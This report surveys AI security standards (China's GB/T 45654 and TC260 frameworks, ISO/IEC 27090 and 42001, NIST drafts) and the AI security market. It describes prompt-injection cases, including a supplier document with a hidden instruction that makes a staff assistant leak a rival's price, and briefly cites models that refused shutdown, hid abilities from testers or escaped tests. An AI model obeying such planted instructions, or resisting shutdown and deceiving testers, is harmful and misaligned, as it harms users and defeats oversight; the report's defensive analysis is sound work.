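The Chinese word *ānquán* means both safety and security. The drafters' English title for GB/T 45654 uses "security". CSET's translators mostly chose "safety", reasoning that the text mainly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate sabotage.

The requirements list 31 security risks, none of which is an attack on the AI system. Eight are violations of core socialist values, such as inciting separatism, harming the national image, promoting terrorism and spreading pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations, including breach of copyright, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

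The standard also covers attacks. Providers must continuously monitor user input for injection attacks, data theft and adversarial inputs. They must also audit the code and frameworks they use, look for backdoors, separate the training environment from the one that serves users, and maintain backups. But the assessor checks nearly all of these duties by reading documents. For injection attacks, the assessor looks for a monitoring system, a technical plan for detecting attacks, and logs. The standard doesn't require anyone to launch an attack and measure how often it succeeds. Its numerical requirements apply to content, and its provisions on attacks leave an assessor with much the same difficulty as the broad provisions of ETSI's baseline.

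If a customer tricks the retailer's chatbot into issuing a refund he isn't owed, the chatbot's reply would count as acceptable, because a polite confirmation contains no prohibited content. An accurate answer on a subject that the Chinese government censors could count as a failure, even though nobody attacked the chatbot.

The refusal tests add to the political effect. A model fails if it refuses more than 5 per cent of the ordinary questions about China's political system and history, but its answers must also avoid harming the national image. Providers therefore have an incentive to train their models to give officially acceptable answers rather than refuse.

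The keyword list, question banks and classification models all derive from the list of risks, so a country that adopted the text but replaced that list would have to rebuild all three. It would also have to drop or rewrite the clause on foreign data, in which "foreign" includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. It could still use the procedure for measuring how often a model produces unwanted content and how often it refuses legitimate questions. However, a Chinese supplier's pass would not show a foreign buyer that its product resists prompt injection.

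The double meaning can also mislead people surveying standards, who may see "security requirements" in the English title and conclude that the subject already has a standard. Chinese companies and institutes contribute heavily to the ITU's security group, so people drafting the same document there could easily use "security" in different senses.

### Labels on generated content

Article 12 of the Interim Measures requires providers to label generated images and videos. The mandatory standard for labelling, GB 45438-2025, took effect on 1 September 2025, according to *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026), a guide by the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions. The standard distinguishes explicit labels, which people can see or hear, such as a line of text on a picture, from implicit labels, which are stored in the file's data for software to read.

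Labels are easier to make compulsory than resistance to attack, because an inspector can check a file for them. They protect the people who see the content but not the AI system. They also depend on an honest provider, since a fraudster who runs a downloaded model on his own computer can leave them out. Labels stored in a file's metadata may be lost when someone takes a screenshot. The ITU's rejected watermarking guideline dealt with marks in the content itself, which are harder to remove.

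### Forty-three standards and a framework

GB/T 45654 is part of a larger programme. SESEC's *Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Security Standards in China* (December 2024) reported that TC260's plan contained 43 ongoing and planned standards in five groups: general matters such as terminology, supporting foundations such as data security, key technologies such as agents, security management, and particular products and applications. Several of them specify how companies can carry out an article of the Interim Measures. For example, Article 8 requires clear rules for the people who label training data, and a separate standard sets out those rules.

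Some of the planned documents have since appeared. The *Cybersecurity technology* (2025) specification on data annotation, GB/T 45674, came into force on the same day as GB/T 45654. A security framework for AI computing platforms, GB/T 45958, was a consultation draft in December 2024 and is now also in force. SESEC expected that the standards supporting the Interim Measures would very probably become mandatory. So far the labelling standard has become mandatory, while those on basic requirements and annotation remain recommendations.

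TC260 also publishes an AI Safety Governance Framework, a general account of risks and countermeasures that it has reissued every September since 2024. The current version came out on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework covers attacks in much more detail than GB/T 45654 does. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes malicious instructions in a model's input, tampering with weights, and the poisoning of training data, web sources, document collections and an agent's memory. For agents, it also covers stolen credentials, excessive permissions and hijacked tools.

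The framework covers two of the subjects that the drafters left out of GB/T 45654. One is the risk that foreign export controls will cut off chips and software. The other is the risk that AI escapes human control. The framework now includes examples of models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers or broke out of a test into real systems. It has broadened while the testable standard has narrowed, which makes sense if nobody yet knows how to set a pass mark for such behaviour.

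The most detailed new part is an appendix on managing the risks of agents. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, compares it to personnel management. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a person approves risky actions, and the organisation withdraws an agent's credentials when retiring it. The commentary adds that the new framework grades risks on five levels and that detailed rules for each industry will follow.

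In January 2026, TC260 circulated *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), a draft guide on using AI safely. Its drafters included two state banks and several ministries' information centres. In May, TC260 published AI ethics and safety guidelines that create no new rules, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines*. The same month, the regulator and two other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents. Under these, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

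China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on the safety of agents. In Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, calls it the first of its kind in the world. Its importance will depend on its wording. If it required only documents about attacks, it would have the same weakness as GB/T 45654, despite its greater legal force.

### The case for precise tests, and the objections

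GB/T 45654 specifies how many questions a provider should write, how many to draw and what score to reach. Two assessors using the same questions and marking rules should get similar results. That comes close to the reproducible tests that the European Commission wants from harmonised standards, and it especially helps small companies. The refusal tests are particularly well designed because they penalise excessive caution as well as bad answers.

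The main objection to the test is that the provider writes the questions and marks the answers itself. The minimum numbers of questions for each risk add up to only 1,130 of the 2,000, so the provider can fill the rest with easy ones. The standard also suggests using a bank of test questions to improve the model and then testing it again. It doesn't require the provider to keep the final test questions out of training, so a model may score well mainly because it has seen them before.

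Outside assessors and regulators can address this problem by applying the same method with questions the provider has never seen, and the monthly updates make memorised answers less useful. However, in a note to its translation of the State Administration for Market Regulation's text, CSET doubts how far the stricter measures can be enforced when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

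A second objection is that the number is arbitrary. The standard gives no reason for choosing 90 per cent, and companies tend to aim just above whatever mark they are set. Still, people can criticise and raise an arbitrary floor, and by publishing one China has shown how much failure it will tolerate, which few other texts on AI security specify.

The political content is harder to excuse. Defenders can point out that every country bans some material, and that many of the 31 risks, such as discrimination, defamation and breach of privacy, would be familiar to a European regulator. Because the list is in an appendix, another country could replace it with its own. But a government that wants to silence its critics could do the same, and the test would measure compliance with that list just as precisely.

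Attack testing could borrow the form of the Chinese test, with 1,000 attempted prompt injections in place of 1,000 questions about content, but it should not use the same pass mark. A failure rate of 10 per cent may be tolerable if a failure means that one user reads an offensive sentence. But if each attempt to trick a chatbot into issuing a refund had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, an attacker would need only seven attempts for a better than even chance of getting the money.

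## Extending existing security standards to AI: ISO/IEC 27090 and the NIST drafts

China wrote a new test for generative AI, while ISO/IEC and NIST have mostly kept the security standards that organisations already use and added material on what AI changes. A company that already organises its security around one of these standards then has only the additions to learn, and its auditors can work much as before. This approach works only if the older controls fit AI well enough for additions to fill the gaps.

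### What ISO/IEC 27001 already covers

ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for an information security management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and regular reviews through which an organisation protects its information. The organisation lists the risks to its information, chooses controls to reduce them, and compares those controls with a reference list of 93 in the standard's Annex A, from staff screening to encryption. In a "statement of applicability", it names the controls it uses and justifies leaving out any on the list. An outside auditor checks all this before issuing a certificate.

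The 93 controls in ISO/IEC 27001 don't mention AI, but many apply to it. The access controls protect model weights as they would any valuable file. The supplier controls cover a company that rents out a model, and the control on deleting information covers conversations left on an old server after a chatbot is retired. The standard is much less useful against poisoned training data or prompt injection. A company may add controls for these from any source, but it has to identify the threats itself first.

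The company also decides which parts of its business the system covers, so the retailer from the earlier examples could hold a valid certificate for its warehouses and payment systems even if the audit didn't include its chatbot.

### What ISO/IEC 27090 adds

ISO/IEC 27090 describes AI threats that a company might not think of. SC 27, the information security subcommittee that also maintains ISO/IEC 27001, wrote it, rather than the AI subcommittee, SC 42. DIN's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* (2026), the entry for the June 2026 final draft, lists SC 27's working group on security controls and services as responsible. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, an independent commentary, the group started work in 2022 and ISO published the first edition in October 2026. BSI lists the British edition as *BS ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026).

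The standard covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, including data and model poisoning, inputs crafted to mislead a model, membership inference, model theft and prompt injection. Each gets about a page on what the attack is, what it could do to the organisation, and how to detect it and limit the damage. One clause covers how defences affect the threats and each other. Separate annexes match attacks to the stages of a system's life and describe AI versions of conventional attacks.

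ISO27001security criticises the standard for concentrating on determined outside attackers and largely ignoring insiders, design flaws and accidents. It also questions the emphasis on detecting attacks, because some general-purpose controls work without detecting anything. The second criticism is fair, since limiting a chatbot's permissions is one such control.

ISO describes ISO/IEC 27090 as guidance, so an auditor cannot certify a company against it. Auditors can still check its advice through ISO/IEC 27001. If a company adopts the advice on prompt injection and lists it in its statement of applicability, its auditor will want evidence that the company follows it. But the company chooses which advice to list and how strictly to apply it, and it can leave out the whole subject if it can justify that in its risk assessment.

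### What ISO/IEC 42001 demands on security

Auditors already certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard for AI. It works much like ISO/IEC 27001, with a risk assessment, a statement of applicability and its own reference list of 38 controls. It also requires companies to assess how an AI system could affect individuals and society.

Several of the 38 controls help with security. The company must define how it records where its data came from and decide when its AI systems keep event logs, at minimum while they are in use. It must also allocate responsibilities between itself, its suppliers and its customers. The guidance on operating AI systems recommends identifying threats specific to AI, such as data poisoning, model theft and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers.

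The company decides nearly everything else, including which threats matter, how much risk it will accept and how to test its defences. Security appears in an informative annex as one of several objectives that a company might set for its use of AI. One certified company might test its own chatbot with 1,000 prompt injections a week, while another records that it has considered the risk and accepts it. An auditor could pass both if each had followed its own procedure.

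Standards on AI also need a common vocabulary. ISO/IEC 27090 draws on ISO/IEC 22989, the AI terminology standard, for its description of the AI system life cycle. That standard came out in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, and a 2025 draft amendment adds the generative AI terms it lacked.

### NIST's control overlays

NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, SP 800-53, is much longer than the ISO/IEC list, with more than 1,000 controls and enhancements (stricter additions to a control). US federal agencies have to use it, and many companies choose to. To decide which controls to apply, an agency rates the harm a failure of its system would cause as low, moderate or high, and starts from the baseline, a ready-made selection of controls for that level.

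An overlay adapts such a selection to a particular kind of system. According to NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, it is a fully specified set of controls, enhancements and supplementary guidance. NIST proposes overlays for five uses of AI:

- adapting and using a generative assistant;
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies;
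- using a single AI agent;
- using several agents together;
- developing AI.

NIST (2025) explained that the last of these would connect the catalogue to its existing advice on secure development and on the misuse of powerful models. The overlays are voluntary, and NIST says organisations can use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

Following an executive order of 29 September 2026, US agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST's project page is now titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, but older documents keep their titles, so readers have to search for both terms. Only the label has changed, so "predictive SI" includes software that predicts when a pump will fail, which most people would not call superintelligence.

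The fullest draft is NIST's (2026) annotated outline for predictive AI, issued in January. It starts from a list of known attacks on AI and matches each to controls in the catalogue. It then notes which of these controls an organisation should already have if it applies the moderate baseline, and adjusts the wording, open values or explanation of each control to suit AI.

The outline covers 11 controls in this way, all from the existing catalogue and five of them already in the moderate baseline. None of the entries changes what the control requires. Ten add only an explanation. The eleventh, on vulnerability scanning, also fills in when the organisation should scan, which is when it deploys a system and after significant changes to the model. NIST lists another 48 controls for possible inclusion, among them automatic voltage controls, and invites suggestions for new ones.

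The project is late. Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025) reported that in August 2025 NIST planned to publish a draft of the first overlay in the fiscal year ending September 2026. On 20 October 2026 the January outline was still the latest draft on the project's page. The volume on generative AI will follow the one on predictive AI, and NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

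### The taxonomy of attacks

The drafters take their list of attacks from the NIST report AI 100-2, which classifies attacks on machine learning by the type of system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker's capabilities matter because a defence that stops someone who can only query a model through an API may do nothing against someone who has copied its weights. Each attack also has a code, so overlay writers can show exactly which threat a control addresses.

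The last final edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* dates from 24 March 2025, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025). Its successor is a draft of 9 November 2026 with the new number SP 2400-102. Hamin (2026) wrote it with co-authors from NIST, Northeastern University, the company ElevenLabs and the UK AI Security Institute. It mainly adds attacks on AI agents, which get their own index (NIST, 2026). Comments close on 18 December 2026. The overlay team's January outline cites the 2025 edition, so the team will have to check its references once the new edition is final.

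### The Cyber AI Profile

Overlays are for people who configure systems, and NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is for those who plan and budget for security. The framework lists 106 outcomes under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A profile applies the framework to a particular subject.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), preliminary draft IR 8596, covers the framework's outcomes in three focus areas. Only "Secure", which is about protecting AI systems, is AI security in the narrow sense. "Defend" is about using AI in an organisation's own defence, and "Thwart" is about resisting attackers who use AI.

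NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile proposes a priority for each outcome in each focus area: 1 (high), 2 (moderate) or 3 (foundational, which does not mean low). The same outcome can have very different priorities across the three areas. Keeping software patched gets a 3 for securing AI systems, because it works the same way as for other software, but a 1 for resisting attackers, because they can use AI to find unpatched flaws.

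NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft, and many readers found the priorities unclear. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a working session that April, favored dropping them. It argued that priorities differ between a hospital and a shop, may conflict with those in other profiles, and go out of date quickly. A security manager might also struggle to get money for something NIST had marked as lowest priority. These are good reasons, but a small firm would lose some useful help in deciding which of the 106 outcomes to work on first.

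The project's page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, gives its status as "Reviewing Comments", so the preliminary draft of December 2025 remains the current text.

| Document | Latest version | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | 2022, amended 2024 | Certifiable requirements for managing information security |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | First edition, October 2026 | Guidance on attacks against AI systems |
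| ISO/IEC 42001 | First edition, 2023 | Certifiable requirements for managing AI |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | 2022; draft amendment on generative AI, 2025 | Terminology |
| NIST control overlays (IR 8605 series) | Annotated outline for predictive AI, January 2026 | Voluntary selection and explanation of controls |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | Voluntary planning guide |
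| NIST attack taxonomy | Final edition, March 2025; draft successor, November 2026 | Classification of attacks |

### One control, applied to a company's own documents

The retailer might also want an assistant that uses internal documents, such as supplier contracts, the staff handbook and salary reviews, to answer staff questions. Software splits the documents into short passages and stores each one with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an employee asks a question, the software finds the passages closest in meaning and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer.

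A warehouse supervisor asks an AI assistant what the night-shift manager earns. The file server would not let the supervisor open the salary reviews. But the software that prepared the passages the assistant searches used its own account, which can read everything, and stored them in a new database without the original permissions. The assistant finds the right passage and answers, although the file server's access control never failed.

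Both systems of standards have a control for this. Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 requires the company to restrict access to the information itself, not just to the server where the company first stored it, so a good auditor should find the fault. The corresponding control in SP 800-53 is least privilege, which means giving each user and program only the access its work requires. In its January outline, NIST applies this to models, services and data pipelines as well as people, and suggests giving each service its own identity. The indexing software here already has its own identity, so that advice isn't enough, and the assistant must also take account of who is asking.

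The existing access control is enough to fix this if the company applies it during the search. The company stores the permissions with each passage, and the search software discards any passage the employee may not read before the model receives anything. The model then can't reveal those passages, however the question is worded. An assessor can test this by logging in as the supervisor, asking about salaries and checking which passages the search returned.

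Megas and colleagues are less optimistic about searching by meaning. They conclude that it is harder to control which data a semantic search shares than with an ordinary database query, where the programmer can tightly restrict what comes back. This is true within the set of passages an employee is allowed to read. The supervisor might ask about shift patterns and also get a passage about a colleague's sick leave, if both are in a file open to supervisors. But permissions can limit that set as strictly as in any database.

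Access restriction works less well if the retailer fine-tunes the model on its documents, because permissions belong to files and the trained weights have no record of which file a fact came from. Megas and colleagues advise treating a model as no less sensitive than its training data and the data it can reach in use. The retailer can then only allow or refuse access to the whole model. It could train the model only on documents that every employee may read, and use the search software for the salary reviews.

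The control fails when the attack comes through a document that the employee is allowed to read. For example, a supplier sends a price list with a hidden sentence telling any AI system to quote the lowest rival offer in its reply. When the purchasing manager asks the assistant to draft an answer, the search software correctly fetches the price list and the rivals' offers, because the manager may see both. The model follows the hidden sentence, and if the manager doesn't read the draft carefully, the supplier learns the lowest competing price. Access control doesn't prevent this because it only determines who may read a document, and the harm came from what the document made the model do.

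The obvious next control is input checking, which SP 800-53 includes. It works well on a web form, where a date field can reject anything that isn't a date. For malicious commands, the January outline recommends examining incoming data much as one would for SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a form. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no such separation between the manager's request and the supplier's price list.

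The retailer can still remove invisible text and reject unusual file types. But no format rule would catch a visible sentence such as "please mention the best competing offer", which looks like ordinary business correspondence. NIST's outline is for predictive AI, though, whose inputs are often numbers or fixed fields. Even there, the advice is hard to apply to one of the outline's two examples, a system that screens CVs from the public. The volume on generative AI will need different advice.

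| Question for the retailer | ISO/IEC | NIST | Does the older control suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May this employee read the document? | ISO/IEC 27001, access restriction | SP 800-53, least privilege | Yes |
| Does the assistant respect the employee's permissions? | The same | The same, with the outline's advice on service identities | Yes, if the search software filters passages first |
| Who may use a model trained on the documents? | The same | Profile's advice on data in use | Only for the model as a whole |
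| Does a permitted document contain instructions for the model? | ISO/IEC 27090, prompt injection | SP 800-53, input validation | No |

### Is AI security mostly ordinary security?

NIST reports that organisations it worked with on the profile consistently urged it to build on existing practice instead of inventing something new for AI. It gives the example of encryption, which protects stored model weights in the same way as any other stored data. The preliminary draft gives this view some support. For nine of the framework's 22 "protect" outcomes, Megas and colleagues wrote that "standard cybersecurity practices apply" to securing AI systems. The staff assistant also supports this view, since its most embarrassing leak came from an account with too much access.

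Extending existing standards can also make better use of security staff. Under separate AI rules, a company's limited security staff could end up working on exotic attacks while someone copies the model from a badly protected server. A firm that already runs ISO/IEC 27001 or the moderate baseline can add AI to its existing reviews, logs and supplier checks at modest cost. Extension offers rather little to a firm without either. NIST's outline assumes that close to 300 controls are already in place, which few small retailers could claim.

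Some commenters on the profile disagreed, arguing that prompt attacks, model theft and training data risks go beyond standard controls, and that the phrase about standard practices could hide what AI changes. Some wanted minimum standards for records of what AI systems do, agent privileges and tests after recovery.

After an ordinary break-in, a company finds the flaw, installs a patch and restores a clean backup. If the flaw lies in how an AI model responds to certain inputs, earlier versions may share it, so restoring a backup may not help, and Megas and colleagues warn that building a resistant replacement may be hard. NIST has since reached a similar view of incidents in general. After a workshop with more than 400 participants, it concluded that response procedures written for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" with AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response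 Road Map*. NIST plans to revise its main guidance on incident response and is considering what companies should log.

Counting controls cannot settle the matter. All 11 worked entries in the overlay outline come from the old catalogue, partly because the drafters began by matching attacks to that catalogue. Applying an old control to AI can also raise a new problem. One of the 11 covers quality metrics for software development, which in the outline can include benchmarks for how well a model resists known attacks. NIST expects organisations not to deploy a model that misses its metrics, but each company still has to devise its own benchmarks.

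The two sides are partly talking about different things. Ordinary controls are good at limiting what an attacker can reach through a model, and most companies would probably benefit most from working on that next. But a company learns little from these controls about how easily someone can make the model misbehave, and neither ISO/IEC 27090 nor the NIST drafts provide attack tests with pass marks to measure it.

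NIST could have made the boundary clearer in the profile. One of its four options for replacing the priorities was a scale rating how much AI changes each outcome (minimally, significantly or substantially). A security manager could have used it to see which existing procedures to leave alone, but NIST preferred to have no scale.

It also proposed replacing the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" with "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified." The new phrase is more modest, because failing to identify a difference doesn't show that there is none. But under NIST's preferred definition, it still means that the organisation's existing security programme is "sufficient for AI systems", which a newly discovered attack could disprove.

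## The market for AI security products, audits and certificates

Standards bodies have not yet agreed on attack tests with pass marks, so suppliers of AI security each measure protection in their own way. These suppliers sell software, testing, audits, certificates, training and insurance.

### What suppliers sell

The retailer from the earlier examples, with its customer chatbot and staff assistant, would probably look at filters first. A filter is software that checks each message before the model receives it and each answer before the customer sees it. It might block a message that looks like a prompt injection, or an answer that contains somebody else's address. A supplier that measures its detection rate on old, well-known attacks will get a better figure than one that uses new attacks, and the retailer can't tell which attacks each supplier used.

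A filter on a company's chatbot does not stop employees from pasting sales figures into one they chose themselves. The research firm Gartner surveyed 175 employees between May and November 2025 and found that 57 per cent used personal generative AI accounts for work, according to Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner's $5.95 trillion AI forecast* (2026). A third admitted putting sensitive information into tools their employer had not approved. Employers can buy software that lists the AI services their staff use and blocks some of them.

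| What suppliers sell | Typical buyer | What a standard could change for the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Filters for a model's inputs and outputs | A company that runs a chatbot | Detection rates and false alarms measured by the same test |
| Attack testing | A developer or operator, often before launch | Comparable reports from different testers |
| Monitoring of AI use | An employer | Logs in a common format, which makes it cheaper to change supplier |
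| Protection for agents | A company whose agents act in its own systems | One product able to control agents from several makers |
| Audits and certificates | A supplier that wants to reassure its customers | One certificate in place of many customers' questionnaires |
| Training and professional exams | Security staff and their employers | A shared vocabulary and syllabus |
| Insurance | A company that can't bear the cost of an attack alone | A known set of safeguards that lowers the premium |

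*Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026), commissioned by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, draws on interviews with 50 AI security providers conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. The service they mentioned most was penetration testing, in which hired specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. For AI systems this can include attempts to manipulate the model. Some providers had devised their own evaluation methods, so a customer that hired two of them might struggle to compare their reports.

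Prices would not help a buyer choose. Providers estimated what a typical customer pays each year for each of 236 services. About a third of the services were free, and slightly more than a third cost £50,000 or more. Several providers said that their prices depend on the size of the customer and the scope of the work, and a few were still at the proof-of-concept stage. Coverage was also uneven. More than three-quarters of providers said that a main aim of one of their services was to help customers evaluate threats, but 27 per cent offered nothing for disposing of data and models, a step that ETSI's baseline standard requires.

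The survey also contains the best evidence so far that companies use that baseline, EN 304 223. When asked which guidelines they refer to when creating or selling services, 48 per cent of the providers named it without prompting. ETSI adopted the standard in the middle of the survey, so some providers probably meant its earlier edition. Only 14 per cent referred to it when dealing with clients. The providers are sellers describing themselves to a department that helped create the standard, so the figures are weak evidence of whether buyers ask for it.

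### Large security firms buy the specialists

Large security companies have been buying the start-ups that developed many of the products for protecting AI. Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* counted eight large vendors that spent more than $2 billion on such start-ups in 18 months. Most of the 2025 dates below come from a list by Security Careers Help, a careers site.

| Buyer | Start-up | Date |
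|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | 28 April 2025 |
| Tenable | Apex Security | 29 May 2025 |
| Snyk | Invariant Labs | 24 June 2025 |
| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | 5 August 2025 |
| Cato Networks | Aim Security | 3 September 2025 |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | 11 September 2025 |
| Check Point | Lakera | 16 September 2025 |
| CrowdStrike | Pangea | 16 September 2025 |
| Zscaler | SPLX | 3 November 2025 |
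| CrowdStrike | SGNL | January 2026 |
| Palo Alto Networks | Console | 1 September 2026 |

Prices are harder to establish. SecurityBuzz reported that SentinelOne was paying for Prompt Security in cash and stock. CyberDB's *Cybersecurity M&A in 2025* estimates about $300 million for Lakera and $260 million for Pangea. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike paid far more for SGNL, $740 million, but SGNL manages identities and access, a much older line of security work.

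Buyers turned to AI agents in 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported that Check Point, Sophos, Proofpoint and Palo Alto Networks all announced deals in this field in February. Palo Alto Networks' headline announcing its purchase of Console said it would "agentify" security, which suggests that the company wanted agents to do security work at least as much as it wanted to protect them. Three weeks later it launched a service built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

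CRN's *10 Big Cybersecurity Acquisition Deals In 2025* (2025) attributes much of the buying to vendors' need to keep up with AI, both as a tool for defence and as something to protect. Cloud companies also offer filters, such as Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails and Microsoft's Prompt Shields, so a retailer that rents its model from one of them can add a filter without finding another supplier. Model companies are also buying, and *Cybersecurity M&A Targets AI Agents and Browser Security* (Curry, 2026) includes OpenAI among the recent buyers.

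A bundle is convenient for a small company with no security specialist, but the company may never compare the bundled filter with a rival's, because the filter comes with something it already pays for. A customer that buys both a filter and the test of that filter from one vendor also needs a test method that someone else wrote. CyberDB, for example, lists Lakera as both protecting language models and "red teaming" them, which means attacking them to find weaknesses.

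Britain still has many AI security providers despite consolidation. DSIT's researchers identified 66 in 2025 and 111 a year later, although the counts come from two separate studies and part of the rise may be due to better searching.

### Two estimates, eighteen times apart

In May 2026 Gartner (2026) forecast that the world would spend $51.3 billion on "AI cybersecurity" that year. In August Gartner (2026) forecast $2.8 billion for "securing AI" in the same year, about one-eighteenth as much.

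The two figures differ because they cover different products. *Gartner sees securing AI market hit USD $4.8bn in 2027* (Tarre, 2026) defines "securing AI" as tools that protect models, applications and a company's own use of AI. Software Strategies Blog reports that AI cybersecurity also includes "AI-amplified security", meaning security products that use AI, such as a scanner that spots intruders with machine learning. The difference between the two figures, about $48.5 billion, is spending on those products. A standard for protecting AI systems would cover less than 6 per cent of the spending in the headline figure.

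Other firms' estimates differ widely from Gartner's even when the definitions are similar. Stratistics MRC's *AI Security Market Forecasts to 2034* defines AI security as tools that use machine learning to find and stop threats, and puts the market at $24.6 billion in 2026, about half of Gartner's figure for a similar category. For the narrower category of software that protects AI, *Global AI Security Solutions Software Market Growth (Status and Outlook) 2026-2032* estimates a market of $252 million in 2025 and expects growth of 5.4 per cent a year, whereas Gartner's August table implies about $1.5 billion for 2025 and growth of 83 per cent in 2026.

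Gartner's smaller figure, $2.8 billion, is the right one for AI security as defined here, but it is also too uncertain for a committee to base a decision on. Almost half of it is in a segment called "other", so it's unclear what customers are buying. Gartner's published figures can also be hard to reconcile. In February, Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) put AI governance spending at $492 million for 2026, while the August table has $275 million for AI governance platforms. The February figure may cover more than platforms.

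More basically, market size measures spending, and some of the best protection costs little. If the retailer removes the chatbot's power to issue refunds, it spends nothing, so market estimates leave the change out. A standards committee that ranked subjects by revenue would favour whatever vendors already sell, whether or not anyone can test it in a repeatable way.

### How many companies protect their AI

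Surveys of users are a better guide to need. DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), an official British survey, is based on interviews with a random sample of 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025, weighted to represent all businesses with employees. It found that 21 per cent had adopted AI tools, rising to 45 per cent among large businesses. Another 10 per cent were adopting AI or actively considering it. *ISO/IEC 42001*, from Estonia's standards body EVS, gives a similar figure for the EU, 20 per cent of enterprises in 2025.

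Of the British businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI, 24 per cent had security practices to manage its risks, 38 per cent planned to introduce some within a year, and 31 per cent had no plans to. These businesses include some that had not yet adopted AI, so the figures don't show that three-quarters of AI users lack such practices. Security staff also often fail to carry out such plans within a year.

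The official survey had no question about reasons. The best evidence on them is older and weaker, and comes from DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024), based on interviews with 350 businesses in January and February 2024. All used AI or planned to. DSIT did not weight the answers, so they describe only the businesses that took part. Among the 239 already using AI, 47 per cent had no security practices specific to AI and 13 per cent didn't know whether they had any.

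Of those without such practices, or with no intention of adopting them, 14 per cent had not thought about it or knew too little, and another 14 per cent said they didn't use AI for anything sensitive. Eleven per cent said they used it too little to justify special measures, and 10 per cent thought their general security covered it. Some of these reasons are good. A firm that uses a chatbot to polish its advertisements has little to lose from a prompt injection, and NIST's drafts support the view that ordinary controls are enough.

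More worrying, 29 per cent of the 150 businesses that had or planned AI security practices couldn't say what those practices were or would be. The most common answer from the rest was "firewalls for AI". When DSIT asked all 350 businesses whether they expected AI companies to build particular security features into their products, 39 per cent said no and 33 per cent were unsure. Suppliers have little reason to compete on security when most customers don't know what to ask for.

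The sellers in the 2026 mapping survey gave a similar account, though they have an obvious interest in doing so. When clients showed little interest, providers most often said the clients did not consider security a priority, underestimated the risk of a breach or thought existing measures were enough. About 70 per cent of providers said a substantial increase in demand would encourage them to offer more, and about half said legislation would.

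### Who holds certificates, and why

ISO keeps no official count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. NovelVista, which sells training in the standard, cites industry estimates of about 350 certified organisations worldwide in mid-2026. This second-hand figure is rough, but it is consistent with BSI (2026), which sells these audits and wrote in April that "only a small number" had certificates. In an earlier BSI survey, 26 per cent of respondents said their organisation was taking steps to align with the standard, but aligning does not commit an organisation to an audit.

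Accreditation bodies check the auditors. The British, American and Dutch bodies have accredited BSI for ISO/IEC 42001, and the American body has accredited DQS, a German auditor. Bureau Veritas also sells accredited certification. In July 2025, about a year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001 came out, ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets out what an auditor of AI management systems must be able to do.

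The claims in an AI certificate can be narrow. In April 2026, a certification body audited the Danish company Auditdata and certified its use of AI in software development, consulting and internal processes (Auditdata 2026). The certificate states that it does not authorise the labelling of products.

Companies might want an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate because customers demand it, because the law does or because it looks good. The law is the weakest explanation so far. The European Commission found the standard unsuitable for meeting the AI Act, so the certificate brings no presumption of compliance with the Act. Auditors still sell it partly on regulatory expectations, and Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* advertises "Support for Evolving Regulatory and Market Expectations".

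Publicity is clearly part of the appeal of certification. BSI announced in April that the consultancy Sekuro was the first cybersecurity business in Australia to get the certificate. A month earlier, BSI's *SASO is first organization in Saudi Arabia to achieve AIMS certification* (2026) announced the certification of the country's own standards body. Being first in a country is newsworthy only while certificates are rare. Customers matter too, at least according to auditors. The head of one Australian certification company told IT Brief Australia that businesses have long seen certification as necessary "to remain commercially competitive".

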